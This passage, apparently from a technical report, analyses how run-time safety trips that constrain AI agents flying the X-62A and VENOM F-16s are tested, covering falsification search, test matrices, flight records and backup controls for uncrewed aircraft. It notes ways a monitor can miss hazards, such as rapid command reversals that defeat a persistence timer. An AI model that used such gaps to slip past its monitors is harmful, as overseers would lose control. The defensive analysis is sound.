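A run counts only if a monitor needs to trip during it. If that happens in one run in 20, the team has to simulate 600,000 runs to get 30,000 that count. At one minute each, these add up to 10,000 hours of simulated flight. If each of 200 processor cores simulates flight at 100 times real-time speed, the full set takes half an hour, or an hour with the second set of runs.

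Testing for nuisance trips takes fewer runs because the team can tolerate a higher rate of them. To show with the same confidence that they occur less than once in 50 flight hours, the team needs 150 simulated hours with no nuisance trips, or about 390 hours if three occur.

These bounds hold only if the runs are a random sample of the conditions the team expects in flight. Even then, they apply to the simulated aircraft, and an error in the aircraft model could affect every run in the same way.

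### Searching for the worst case

Random runs are good for estimating rates but poor at finding rare failures. If one starting condition in a million causes a failure, 30,000 random runs will probably miss it. A search tool uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next one. It needs a measure of how close each run came to failure, such as

$$\rho = 7 - \max_t N(t),$$

where $N(t)$ is the load factor in g. A run that peaks at 6.9 g has a margin of 0.1 and one that peaks at 6 g has a margin of 1, so the tool tries more conditions like those in the first run. A negative margin means that it has found a failure.

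*ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) gives results from an annual competition between such tools. In one problem, a tool has to make a simulated car exceed a speed of 120 within 20 seconds. Random testing failed in all ten trials of up to 1,500 simulations each. CRLFal, a new tool that uses reinforcement learning to choose the inputs, succeeded in all ten trials, with an average of 31 simulations.

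The competition also includes an F-16. Heidlauf, Collins and colleagues (2018), in *Verification Challenges in F-16 Ground Collision Avoidance and Other Automated Maneuvers*, published the original simulation code so that researchers could try their methods on a realistic aircraft. The full model has 16 variables, 13 for the aircraft and its engine and three for the controller. The benchmark has three levels of difficulty:

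- The easy problems use two variables and test whether the engine controller reaches a set speed in time.
- The medium problems use seven variables and test whether the load factor stays between -2 and 9 g while an autopilot changes altitude.
- The hard problems use all 16 variables and test whether an automatic recovery keeps the aircraft from hitting the ground.

A simple controller can fail even the medium problems. In one example, the autopilot pushes the nose down so hard that the load factor falls below -2 g after half a second.

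In a typical hard problem, the aircraft starts at 3,600 feet, banked at 45 degrees, with its nose 72 degrees below the horizon. The recovery is a simplified version of Auto GCAS's manoeuvre and ends when the nose is above the horizon. Some cases change the aircraft's centre of gravity by up to 25 percent or some of its aerodynamic coefficients by up to 55 percent. A monitor that works only with the standard values may fail when the aircraft carries a different load.

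Heidlauf and colleagues wrote their own recovery logic, unrelated to the real Auto GCAS code. They also left out sensor and actuator models, so the benchmark cannot show how a monitor would perform with a frozen sensor or a slow control surface.

The competition version varies only the starting attitude. The aircraft is banked at 36 to 51 degrees with its nose 63 to 72 degrees below the horizon, and it has to stay above the ground for 15 seconds. In *ARCH-COMP 2025* (Khandait, 2025), four tools each found a crash in all ten trials, using an average of 1 to 389 simulations depending on the tool.

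This is strong evidence that the benchmark's recovery logic is unsafe from some of these starting conditions, though the organisers' independent checker could not confirm the crashes because it did not support the F-16 problem. It is weaker evidence that the search methods are effective, because nobody ran random testing on the F-16 problem that year for comparison. The failures may also be easy to find. The participants wrote guidance for one tool that favours the steepest dive and the largest bank angle, and a search that starts there might find a failure immediately.

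The organisers left the benchmark unchanged in 2026, so the 2025 crashes remain relevant. GLLMPro, one of the new tools in 2026, asks a large language model to suggest the next inputs based on the results so far. It discards invalid or repeated suggestions and simulates the rest. This could suit a test team, since a poor suggestion wastes a simulation but cannot make an unsafe monitor pass.

Researchers have also used the F-16 simulator to develop monitors. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (2022) uses a neural network to predict the aircraft's altitude during a ground-collision recovery. It then uses conformal prediction to estimate how wrong the prediction could be, based on the network's errors on a separate set of runs. With 999 such runs, there is at least a 99 percent chance that the error on a new run will be no larger than the 990th smallest error. If that error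 is 60 feet and the network predicts a lowest altitude of 200 feet, the aircraft should stay at or above 140 feet.

The guarantee holds only if the new run comes from the same distribution as the earlier ones. A retrained agent could fly into situations that were rare before, so the team would have to measure the errors again, whereas a fixed threshold needs less maintenance.

### A test matrix for a safety trip

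The range of conditions given to search tools for a fighter flown by an agent should include faults in the agent, the data and the surroundings.

| Condition | What the team varies | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Commands at the maximum rate | Starting load, speed, altitude | A trip keeps the load below 7 g |
| Repeated reversals | Time between reversals, from 0.05 to 2 seconds | A trip fires if the tail keeps moving at its maximum rate |
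| Frozen agent output | The frozen command and how long it lasts | The software disengages the agent within 0.2 seconds |
| Delayed sensor data | Delay, from 0 to 0.5 seconds | The monitor disengages the agent when the data is too old for the delay budget |
| Gusts | Strength, direction and duration | Nuisance trips stay within the permitted rate |
| Starting near a limit | Load factor, dive angle, height above the floor | The aircraft stays within its limits, or the software refuses to engage the agent |

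Rapid reversals can prevent a persistence timer from tripping. Suppose the monitor samples the tail's movement 50 times a second and trips after four consecutive readings past the rate limit in the same direction. Those readings span at least 0.06 seconds. If the agent reverses the tail every 0.05 seconds, the count restarts each time and the monitor never trips, however fast the tail moves. Counting all the readings past the limit in the last fifth of a second, in either direction, would catch these reversals.

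A frozen output from the agent is hard to detect. If it happens during a 4 g turn, the load factor stays within its limit and the surfaces barely move. The software can detect the fault if the agent adds a counter to each command, because the counter stops changing too.

The team also has to test these conditions together. Suppose it lowers the threshold to 5.6 g, so the worst planned pull peaks at 6.8 g. An extra delay of 0.03 seconds raises the peak to 6.98 g, and a gust that adds 0.15 g raises it to 6.95 g. Both cases pass separately, but combined they reach 7.13 g and fail.

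Five settings for each of the six conditions give 15,625 combinations, which is manageable in a fast simulation but not on real hardware. A well-chosen set of 25 runs can cover every pair of settings, and 125 runs can cover every group of three.

### Testing the real computers and the parked aircraft

According to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning*, ACE teams moved from software-in-the-loop simulation, where the flight software runs on ordinary computers, to hardware-in-the-loop simulation before live flight. In hardware-in-the-loop simulation, the software runs on the real flight hardware while a simulator supplies the sensor signals and responds to the commands.

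Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* describes a similar sequence and gives some of the company's criteria for live flight. The agent had to shoot down its opponent in more than 90 percent of the simulated fights it started with the advantage, and lose fewer than 10 percent of those it started on the defensive. Shield AI also measured how smoothly the agent flew and how well it used g. These criteria show whether the agent is worth flying, but the team needs separate criteria for the monitors, because an agent could meet the first two and still trip a monitor in half its fights.

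Hardware tests are especially useful for measuring delays. The delay depends on when in the monitor's sampling cycle a reading crosses the threshold, so the team should repeat the test many times with different timing. The longest delay matters more than the average. If the average is 0.14 seconds but the longest is 0.19, the load can rise 0.24 g more than the 0.15-second budget allows.

The team can also disconnect a cable, restart a computer or stop the agent's software, and confirm each time that control passes to the pilot. But hardware tests usually run in real time, so the 30,000 one-minute runs needed for the missed-trip bound would take 500 hours, or about three weeks without a break. It makes more sense to do those runs in fast simulation and repeat a sample on the hardware to check that the results match.

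For tests with a second aircraft, Hobbs and colleagues describe a build-up in which the lead can be a computer simulation, a piloted ground simulator or a real aircraft. The two simulated leads send substitute signals to the wingman, so the team can test how the wingman responds to bad position data with no risk of a collision between the two.

The final ground checks use the complete aircraft. A parked jet experiences only 1 g, so the team has to feed the monitor an artificial signal. For the trip at 5.8 g, a signal of 5.7 g should leave the agent engaged, and a signal of 5.9 g should disengage it. A frozen signal should also disengage it. Running these three tests for each of VISTA's more than 200 limits would take at least five hours at 30 seconds per test, so the team would want to automate them.

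Each test should also confirm that the F-16 control laws take over and that the display shows the change. The safety pilot's switch needs its own test. Because the artificial signal bypasses the sensor, the team must check the sensor separately. An accelerometer that reads 0.8 g instead of 1 g on a parked, level aircraft would also read low in a turn.

These checks are worth repeating because a broken trip may go unnoticed until it is needed. If a trip breaks at random once in 10,000 hours on average, checking it every two flight hours leaves it broken about 0.01 percent of the time. Checking it only every 200 hours raises that to 1 percent.

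### Repeating the tests when the software changes

The ACE team made 100,000 lines of software changes over 21 flights, an average of almost 5,000 lines per flight. Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* reports that the team sometimes changed flight control software within a day. At that pace, repeating every test after every change would be impractical.

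Regression testing repeats enough of the earlier tests to check whether a change has broken something that used to work. How much to repeat depends on which part changed.

| Part that changed | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| The agent's network | Closed-loop simulation and failure search |
| The connection between the agent and the aircraft | The same, plus tests on the real flight computers |
| The rate limiter or safety filter | The same, plus checks of its logic and new calculations of the trip thresholds |
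| The safety trips | Every test |

This is largely why it was useful to leave VISTA's trips alone during the 2022 upgrade. The evidence for their logic stayed valid while the team changed the agents. Before each flight, a team can check for accidental changes by comparing a digital fingerprint of the installed trip software with that of the approved version.

The thresholds still depend on how fast an agent can make the load rise. The team has to check this rate for each agent, unless a limiter between the agent and the aircraft lets it check once for all agents.

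The simulations for a new agent can run overnight. They should include every condition in which an earlier agent failed, because a retrained network can lose a behaviour it had learned. They should also include new random conditions. If developers keep adjusting an agent until it passes the same 30,000 runs, it may do worse in others, and the statistical bound no longer applies.

Repeated attempts cause a similar problem. A test at 95 percent confidence can have a 5 percent chance of passing an agent whose true missed-trip rate is at the limit. At that rate, a team that tests 20 such agents has a 64 percent chance of passing at least one. The team should record failed attempts as well as the successful one.

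### Allowing for differences between simulation and flight

Shield AI found that simulation and real flight "do not match one-to-one". In early flights, its agent closed on its target too aggressively before taking a gun shot. Pilots suggested a rule that tied closing speed to distance, and engineers added it to the agent's training. Singletary and colleagues measured load-factor overshoots that were impossible in their model, which is a more direct warning for anyone setting a monitor's trip threshold.

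A test team can measure this kind of error by replaying recorded flights in the simulator and comparing the peak loads. If the simulator's peaks are too low by $\bar e$ on average, and the errors have a standard deviation of $s$, the extra margin is

$$m = \bar e + k\,s,$$

where $k$ is larger when there are fewer recordings. Suppose the average error is 0.1 g and the standard deviation is 0.15 g. The following margins cover at least 95 percent of manoeuvres with 95 percent confidence, if the errors follow a normal distribution.

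| Manoeuvres compared | $k$ | Extra margin |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.20 | 0.73 g |
| 10 | 2.91 | 0.54 g |
| 20 | 2.40 | 0.46 g |
| 50 | 2.07 | 0.41 g |

With ten manoeuvres, the trip threshold falls from 5.8 to about 5.3 g. More flight data lets the team raise it part of the way back, but only if the manoeuvres resemble those the agent will fly. A margin based on VISTA's flights with human pilots could therefore be too small.

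The team can also vary the aircraft model, as Heidlauf and colleagues do with aerodynamic coefficients, and require the monitor to pass with every version. This helps guard against errors in known quantities, but it cannot reveal an effect that every version omits, so the first flights should stay well inside the limits.

### What "low risk" means

Before the flight, reviewers from outside the project examine the evidence and rate the risk. US test organisations generally consider how severe an accident would be and how likely it remains after the team's precautions. A test rated as higher risk usually needs approval from a more senior officer.

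The low-risk rating that Gray described to The Air Current means no more risk than normal F-16 flying. It applies to the whole test, including the trips and the safety pilot.

The rating depends heavily on the trips. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent gives a dangerous command on one flight in ten, the trips miss one in 10,000 of these commands, and the safety pilot fails to recover from half of the misses. The agent then causes an accident on one flight in 200,000, compared with one in 20 without the trips.

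If an ordinary F-16 flight had a one in 50,000 chance of a serious accident, the agent would increase that risk by a quarter. Strictly, that is riskier than normal flying, but reviewers would have to judge whether such a small and uncertain increase matters. A rating of low risk probably reflects that judgement more than a precise comparison. The trips' record since the late 1990s helps reviewers judge the risk because, unlike a simulation, it includes real sensors, wiring and pilots.

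The trips are weaker support for the rating when another aircraft is close, because they monitor only the X-62A's own state. Shield AI lists other conditions for stopping a fight, including a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and a minimum separation of 1,000 feet. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 250 metres per second each close a 1,000-foot gap in 0.6 seconds, so a person or an automatic system has to act well before they are that close.

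Permission to fly a test is also much narrower than certification. Colonel James Valpiani, then commandant of the Test Pilot School, told reporters in 2024 that there was no pathway to certify an aircraft controlled by machine learning. A test approval can cover only particular manoeuvres, limits and software, with a safety pilot aboard. To raise the g limit or change the trips, the team has to return to the reviewers with new evidence. Approving a range of agents in advance would be sensible, provided that each passes the same tests behind the same limiter. Otherwise, the review could take longer than the software change.

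## What the live flights have shown

A test approval covers only certain manoeuvres and limits, so a team begins with the easiest and adds one difficulty at a time. If a problem then appears, the latest change is the likely cause. The X-62A's agents went through this kind of build-up before they flew against a real opponent.

### Building up to a dogfight

It makes sense to fly new equipment without an agent first. A scripted controller is useful at this stage because it sends the same commands every time, while an agent might never repeat a manoeuvre closely enough for a clean measurement. For example, the script can command a 2 g turn for ten seconds and then suddenly request 4 g. If the team lowers a trip threshold to 3 g, they can measure how far the load factor overshoots it at loads that cannot hurt the aircraft. In the Have Leash plan, Hobbs and colleagues require the team to plan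 every scenario in advance, script some of them, and try each one in simulation before the flight.

On the X-62A, human pilots did much of this work in autumn 2022. After confirming that the automatic disengagement still worked, the team had the jet imitate an MQ-20 drone, a Learjet and an ordinary F-16, according to Breaking Defense. Because the X-62A is itself a modified F-16, the F-16 imitation let engineers compare the simulation directly with the real aircraft. The agents later flew this imitation too, which removed the quirks of one particular airframe from the results.

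The agents then fought opponents that existed only in software. A simulated opponent can make an agent pull as hard as a real one would, so this stage tests the load-factor protections properly. It tests collision avoidance much less well, because flying through a simulated opponent does no damage.

When a real F-16 joined in September 2023, the agents first defended, then attacked, and finally flew at their opponent head-on. This order follows from how quickly the two aircraft can close on each other. The table's speeds for defending and attacking are illustrative.

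| Stage | Who controls the distance | Closing speed | Time to cover 2,000 feet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent defends | Mostly the human attacker | 30 m/s | 20 s |
| Agent attacks | Mostly the agent | 60 m/s | 10 s |
| Nose to nose | Both | 536 m/s (1,200 mph) | 1.1 s |

When the agent is defending, an experienced pilot behind it can back off. When the agent is attacking, it must judge closing speed itself, and Shield AI's agent attacked too aggressively in early flights. When the two aircraft meet head-on, neither side has time to correct a mistake. In the first-order model used earlier, an aircraft that pulls from 1 g to 5 g moves only about 12 metres off its path in 1.1 seconds, slightly more than an F-16's wingspan.

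Each stage also needs criteria for stopping. Shield AI gives two limits, a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and a minimum separation of 1,000 feet. The altitude limit is generous. Edwards is about 2,300 feet above sea level, so even if the company measures altitude from sea level, the aircraft has about 7,700 feet in which to recover, roughly four times what it needs to pull out of a 45-degree dive at 4 g. The separation limit is too small for anyone to react in a head-on pass, so the planned flight paths have to keep the aircraft apart, for instance by giving each a side to pass on.

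A team should also decide in advance what would halt the build-up itself. For example, an unexplained trip while the agent is defending would be a good reason to postpone the nose-to-nose flights.

### The December 2022 flights

The U.S. Air Force's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet* gives the official count as 12 flight tests between 1 and 16 December 2022, shared by two programmes. ACE's agents fought simulated opponents at close range, and the Air Force Research Laboratory's agents fought one beyond visual range. Both sets of agents had to stay inside the real airspace boundaries.

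Breaking Defense gives about eight sorties for ACE and roughly six for the laboratory, or about 14 in total, though a sortie that carried agents from both programmes may have been counted twice. The first flights slipped to 9 December, so the team flew all the sorties in about a week.

Lockheed Martin's *VISTA X-62 Advancing Autonomy, Changing the Face of Air Power* (2023) reports that the agents flew for more than 17 hours. This is almost certainly the total for the December tests, although Aerospace Testing International describes it as a single "17-plus hour flight".

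The total of 17 hours probably overstates how long the agents were in control. Over 12 flights, it comes to 85 minutes per flight, and VISTA's flights in 1999–2001 averaged 81 minutes from start to finish. A pilot has to take off, climb to the test area, set up each engagement and land, so an agent could hardly have flown for all 85 minutes. Calculating a failure rate per hour requires the time an agent was in control, which is likely to be well under 17 hours.

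An official from the laboratory's programme credited the safety trips with letting the team fly an agent, update it and fly it again within hours, "without encountering airworthiness or safety issues". This is good evidence that the trips made fast changes acceptable to the people in charge, but it doesn't show how often the trips fired.

### The September 2023 dogfights

ACE's agents made 21 flights in three test periods between December 2022 and September 2023, according to The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*. It is unclear whether that count includes the dogfights against a crewed F-16, because Kohler gives 21 as the total for the team's work, but Air & Space Forces Magazine reports 21 flights before the dogfights began.

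In the nose-to-nose engagements, the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 mph, presumably the combined closing speed of two jets each flying at about 600 mph. Air & Space Forces Magazine instead reports that the X-62A flew at Mach 2, which would be over 1,300 mph for one aircraft and far too fast for a turning fight.

The jets flew closer together in later flights. Copp (2024), in *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard*, counts about two dozen similar flights between September 2023 and May 2024. On the flight that carried Kendall, the X-62A flew at more than 550 mph and pulled 5 g, and the two jets came within 1,000 feet of each other. If that distance is exact, they were slightly inside the minimum separation that Shield AI describes, but the reporter may equally have rounded the figure.

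Hefron declined to tell reporters who won the first dogfights because the results are classified. Copp reports that some agents were already beating human pilots, and Shield AI's president, Brandon Tseng, claimed in an interview with The War Zone that the company's fighter agent wins 99.9 percent of its engagements. These claims have little bearing on safety, because an agent can win a fight and still come too close to its opponent or trip a monitor.

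### What the takeover record covers

Kohler reports that pilots "did not have to activate the safety switch at any point during the dogfights". Hefron told reporters that the crew never had to take control away from the agent during the earlier flights. Aerospace America reports the same for the two pilots aboard each flight.

These statements describe only what people did. An automatic trip doesn't require anyone to touch the switch, so an agent could trip a monitor five times in one flight and the statements would still be true. The words "have to" also matter, because the safety pilot takes the aircraft back at the end of every test, even when nothing has gone wrong.

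Kohler's account doesn't include the number of automatic trips or how often a limiter or filter changed a command. The press-briefing reports in Air & Space Forces Magazine and Aerospace America also omit the number of trips. Gray's description of how a trip feels shows that he has experienced some, but he may have been remembering other flights, because VISTA's trips have been disengaging experimental control laws since the 1990s.

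Without a count of trips, the published record fits two very different cases. If the agents gave a dangerous command on one flight in five and the trips caught every one, 21 flights would produce about four trips and no takeovers. Agents that never gave a dangerous command would also produce no takeovers. A developer would regard the first case as a serious problem with the agent.

If the trips work, they act before the safety pilot does, so the pilot should rarely need the switch for an overload, however bad the agent is. Zero takeovers is therefore a combined result of the agent, the trips and a cautious build-up.

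In a DARPA video quoted by The War Zone, a speaker says that there were no violations of the training rules, which set out how pilots may fight each other safely. This is better evidence about the agents' behaviour than an absence of takeovers, because an agent can break a training rule without anyone needing to take over. But trips could have prevented some violations.

The War Zone also reports that the trips include code to help avoid collisions with the ground and other aircraft. That would make them broader than the trips Hobbs and colleagues describe, which check only the aircraft's own state. The difference may come from loose wording, since the Pentagon update quoted by DefenseScoop lists collision avoidance among the safety requirements that the team trained and tested the agents to meet. Training an agent to avoid collisions is useful, but it doesn't provide protection that is independent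 of the agent.

### What zero takeovers can support

Suppose that the 21 flights were comparable and independent, and that pilots took over on none of them. The formula used earlier to count missed trips, rearranged, then gives the highest takeover rate consistent with $n$ such flights at 95 percent confidence:

$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

With no takeovers in 21 flights, the one-sided 95 percent upper confidence limit on the takeover rate is 13 percent. This rules out agents that need a takeover on one flight in five, but not those that need one on one flight in ten. At the one-in-five rate, an agent would have had only about a 1 percent chance of getting through all 21 flights without a takeover.

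The answer depends heavily on which flights belong together.

| Flights without a takeover | Number | 95% upper bound per flight |
|---|---|---|
| ACE flights to September 2023 | 21 | 13% |
| The same, plus 24 later flights if none had a takeover | 45 | 6% |
| A single version of an agent, flown five times | 5 | 45% |
| A single version of an agent, flown once | 1 | 95% |

The lower rows are probably more accurate for any particular agent. Four developers supplied agents, and The War Zone reports that engineers reprogrammed them almost daily. According to Aerospace America, developers often made changes overnight and uploaded them while the jet was taxiing or already airborne. A clean flight by one version of a network is therefore only modest evidence about the version that replaces it.

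The flights also became harder over time. Most of the 21 flights had no real opponent, so they can't support a bound for nose-to-nose dogfights. If only three flights had included real dogfights, the bound for those would be 63 percent.

Pooling the flights makes more sense for judging the whole test system, because the trips, the safety pilots' training and the procedures stayed much the same while the agents changed. The 21 flights without a takeover support the view that the system can test unfamiliar agents. But showing that takeovers occur on fewer than one flight in 1,000 would require about 3,000 flights without one, which would take about 120 years at ACE's pace of 21 flights in ten months.

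A team can learn more from the same number of flights by recording how close each one came to a trip. With a threshold of 5.8 g, an agent that peaks at 4.5 g and one that peaks at 5.7 g both finish with no takeovers and no trips, but a gust or a slightly different opponent could push the second over the threshold. Reporting these peaks would be more useful to outside readers than another statement that nobody used the switch.

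### Missile evasion and live sensors in 2026

In February 2026 Lockheed Martin announced that its agent had flown the X-62A to evade a simulated missile, in a Test Pilot School project called Have Remy. Students helped define the scenario, which the company says involved manoeuvring at the limits of the aircraft's flight envelope. The Aviationist quotes the company's claim that the agents flew more than 100 test points and showed "robust sim-to-real transfer". The number of flights is unclear.

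Missile evasion is a demanding test for the protections because the agent benefits from using all the g available. It is easier than dogfighting in one respect, because no second aircraft needs to be nearby. Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force's X-62A Aircraft Hosts Lockheed Martin's Tactical AI* reports that the agent stayed within structural and handling limits, but it doesn't give peak loads or the number of times the protections tripped.

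Have Remy also tried out algorithms that compare how an agent flies in the air with how it flew in simulation. Lockheed Martin describes them only in general terms, but a simple version would monitor the difference in load factor,

$$e(t) = \lvert N_{\text{flight}}(t) - N_{\text{sim}}(t)\rvert.$$

If the simulator predicts 5.6 g one second into a hard turn and the aircraft reaches only 4.8 g, no trip fires, because 4.8 g is harmless. But the mismatch shows that the simulator is wrong about something, so the trip rates the team calculated with it may be wrong too. Although a monitor that detects such mismatches cannot stop an overload, it can warn the team beforehand to stop relying on its simulations.

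In the HAVE HEAT tests in April 2026, a Legion Pod, an infrared sensor mounted on the jet, tracked a real T-38 and fed the data to the AI agent. Agents in earlier tests had relied more on simulated information about their targets. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) claims 27 AI-controlled intercepts in eight flights. The company does not give the number of attempts, so the success rate is unknown, and it does not mention takeovers or trips.

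Real sensor data adds a new source of error to the agent's commands. An infrared sensor on its own measures direction well but distance poorly, because it only receives heat and has no returning pulse to time. If the target is 3 km away but the software estimates 4 km, an agent closing at 100 metres per second has 30 seconds instead of the estimated 40, which would be harmless in a gentle intercept. At 500 metres per second, it has six seconds instead of the estimated eight.

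A safety filter that used the same estimate would make the same mistake, much as the filter in the stale-data example relied on a frozen position report. The team could avoid this by having the agent use the infrared sensor while the filter uses position reports sent by the T-38. This would work only in testing, since an enemy aircraft will not report its position.

### Third-party agents and enhanced safety rules

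HAVE HOLIDAYS ran alongside HAVE HEAT. According to Kohler, its main parts were an agent from an outside developer, "enhanced safety rules" to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users, and new computer chips for processing sensor data. The team finished ground testing for both projects within three months.

An outside company's agent tests the safeguards more realistically than one from the company that integrated the aircraft, because operators who buy agents from several companies may also know little about how the developers trained those agents.

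Kohler does not report whether the rules ever had to restrain the agent. Kohler describes the agent and the rules as separate parts of the same project and gives no numbers for the limits, the flights or the interventions. A useful follow-up would repeat what the Guardrails team did with a human pilot in September 2024, but with an agent trained to push against the limits.

The new equipment seems to run on the X-62A's mission computer. If the agent and the safety rules both run there, a computer crash or shared fault could disable both at once. The older safety trips act further downstream, in the flight-control computer, so they should still work. A new aircraft that copied the rules without the trips would lack that second protection.

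### VENOM and the Gripen E

The six VENOM F-16s at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida are standard fighters with an added kit, so flying them tests whether the X-62A's methods work on an aircraft without a variable stability system. The build-up was similar to the X-62A's. *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* (King, 2026) describes months of ground tests, check flights by human pilots in June 2026 and the first flights under an agent's control in July. Svan (2026) reports that the pilot flew the take-off and the agent flew most of the flight.

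| | X-62A | VENOM F-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Crew | Two | One on the first flights |
| Connection to the agent | Through the variable stability system | Through an added kit, with the jet's core software unchanged |
| Documented automatic protection | More than 200 safety trips | Limits meant to hold whatever the agent commands |
| How the pilot takes over | Shuts off the experimental systems | Flips a switch |
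| Flight record of the protection | Since the late 1990s | Since 2026 |

King explains in *Autonomous F-16 program advances with modifications, simulations* that the main safeguard is that the agent's commands should not be able to "break the aircraft or pilot". Engineers planned to check this in an F-16 simulator before the jets flew, by confirming that the aircraft stayed inside its envelope whatever the agent commanded.

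Protecting the pilot is harder than protecting the aircraft, because a pilot can black out at loads that the airframe withstands, and on the first VENOM flights nobody else was aboard to notice. A lower limit on g, or on how fast g can build, would make the pilot more likely to stay conscious but the aircraft somewhat less agile.

The kit also includes an auto-throttle, which lets the agent control engine power and gives the pilot another control to take over. If the agent has cut the power in a climb, the pilot has to restore it as well as lower the nose, and a large fighter engine takes a few seconds to build up thrust.

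VENOM's limits may well prove as good as the X-62A's trips, but flights with them have only just begun, and the trips' long record comes from equipment that VENOM does not carry. The Aviationist's *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (2026) quotes an officer's promise that the jets will never fly "without a human component". This is reassuring about the pilot's presence, but it leaves open how much the pilot could do in an overload.

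The Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German company Helsing announced that Helsing's agent, Centaur, had flown a Gripen E fighter on three flights between 28 May and 3 June 2025, with a pilot aboard. The engagements were beyond visual range, and on the last flight the opponent was a real Gripen D. Two aircraft that start 40 km apart and close at 500 metres per second take 80 seconds to meet, so a pilot has much more time to prevent a collision than in ACE's dogfights, but no more time to stop an overload.

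Saab designed the Gripen E so that flight-critical software is separate from the software for tactics and sensors. This should keep a failure in the AI agent's software from disabling the flight controls. But separation alone doesn't protect against a dangerous command, which the flight controls may carry out exactly as given. Comparing the Gripen E with the X-62A would require details of the Gripen's command limits and automatic disengagement, which matter more here than the number of flights.

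### Replacing the safety pilot

The documented US practice is to test AI agents on a crewed stand-in before they fly uncrewed combat aircraft, which will have nobody aboard to take over. An official quoted by the U.S. Air Force said the X-62A shows the value of "crewed, surrogate vehicles". The X-62A can imitate a drone such as the MQ-20, which makes it a closer stand-in than an ordinary fighter.

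Tests on a crewed stand-in leave out some phases of an uncrewed aircraft's flight, however. The Have Leash plan covers only the time between entering and leaving the test range, and a person flies the take-off on both the X-62A and the VENOM jets. An uncrewed aircraft must also taxi, take off, fly to and from the range, and land, and engineers have to validate the software for these phases separately. Conventional autopilot software can handle much of this, so a team has little reason to use a neural network for it.

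Within the test itself, the safety pilot does several jobs that need different replacements.

| The safety pilot's job | What could replace it |
|---|---|
| Flying the aircraft after a trip | A simple, checked controller that recovers and then circles |
| Noticing a problem that no monitor covers | People on the ground with a live data link |
| Seeing other aircraft | Closed airspace, radar and a crewed chase aircraft |
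| Deciding to end the test | A stop command that bypasses the agent's computer |
| Preventing harm when recovery fails | A flight termination system |

On the X-62A, every trip ends with a person flying. On an uncrewed aircraft, the replacement controller matters most, because a trip that only disengaged the agent would leave the aircraft on whatever path it was following. The controller needs to level the wings, recover from a dive, avoid the ground and hold a safe position until the ground crew decides what to do. The F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance already does part of this, and ASTM F3269, the standard for run-time assurance, applies directly to uncrewed aircraft.

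People on the ground can catch only the slower hazards. If a ground supervisor needs 0.7 seconds to react, as the alert safety pilot did in the overload example, and the link takes 0.3 seconds each way, the response takes 1.3 seconds, twice the 0.65 seconds available. The same link is adequate for the airspace boundary, where there are 25 seconds to spare. Ground supervision may be less useful in combat than in testing, where losing a practice fight does no harm. In remarks quoted by DefenseScoop, Kendall argued that a human who tries to intervene in combat will lose.

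The aircraft also has to cope when the link fails. A test team could let the agent continue for one second without a signal and then switch to the backup controller. At 250 metres per second, the aircraft would travel 250 metres before the switch. Waiting ten seconds would avoid more interruptions, but an aircraft heading for a boundary would travel 2.5 km with nobody able to stop it.

A flight termination system, long used on test ranges for missiles and target drones, is the last resort. It deliberately ends the flight before the aircraft can reach people. Cutting the engine may not be enough, because an aircraft that glides seven metres forward for each metre it descends can travel 43 km from 20,000 feet. If the system instead stops the wing from producing lift, an aircraft in level flight at 250 metres per second would come down within about 9 km from that height, even without air resistance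 to slow it. The team has to put the termination line at least that far inside the edge of the cleared area, with an extra margin for wind.

A false termination is also much more serious than a nuisance trip on the X-62A, because it destroys the aircraft instead of just losing a test point. The backup controller should therefore act first and have time to work before the termination system acts, and the two should use separate sensors so that one bad reading cannot trigger both.

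A team can gather evidence for these replacements while a safety pilot is still aboard. It could let the backup controller fly every recovery, starting with deliberate trips during gentle manoeuvres, and ask the pilot to intervene only if the recovery goes wrong. Each intervention would then be evidence against using the controller in place of the pilot. Flights in which the pilot always takes over after a trip don't show whether the controller can recover the aircraft.
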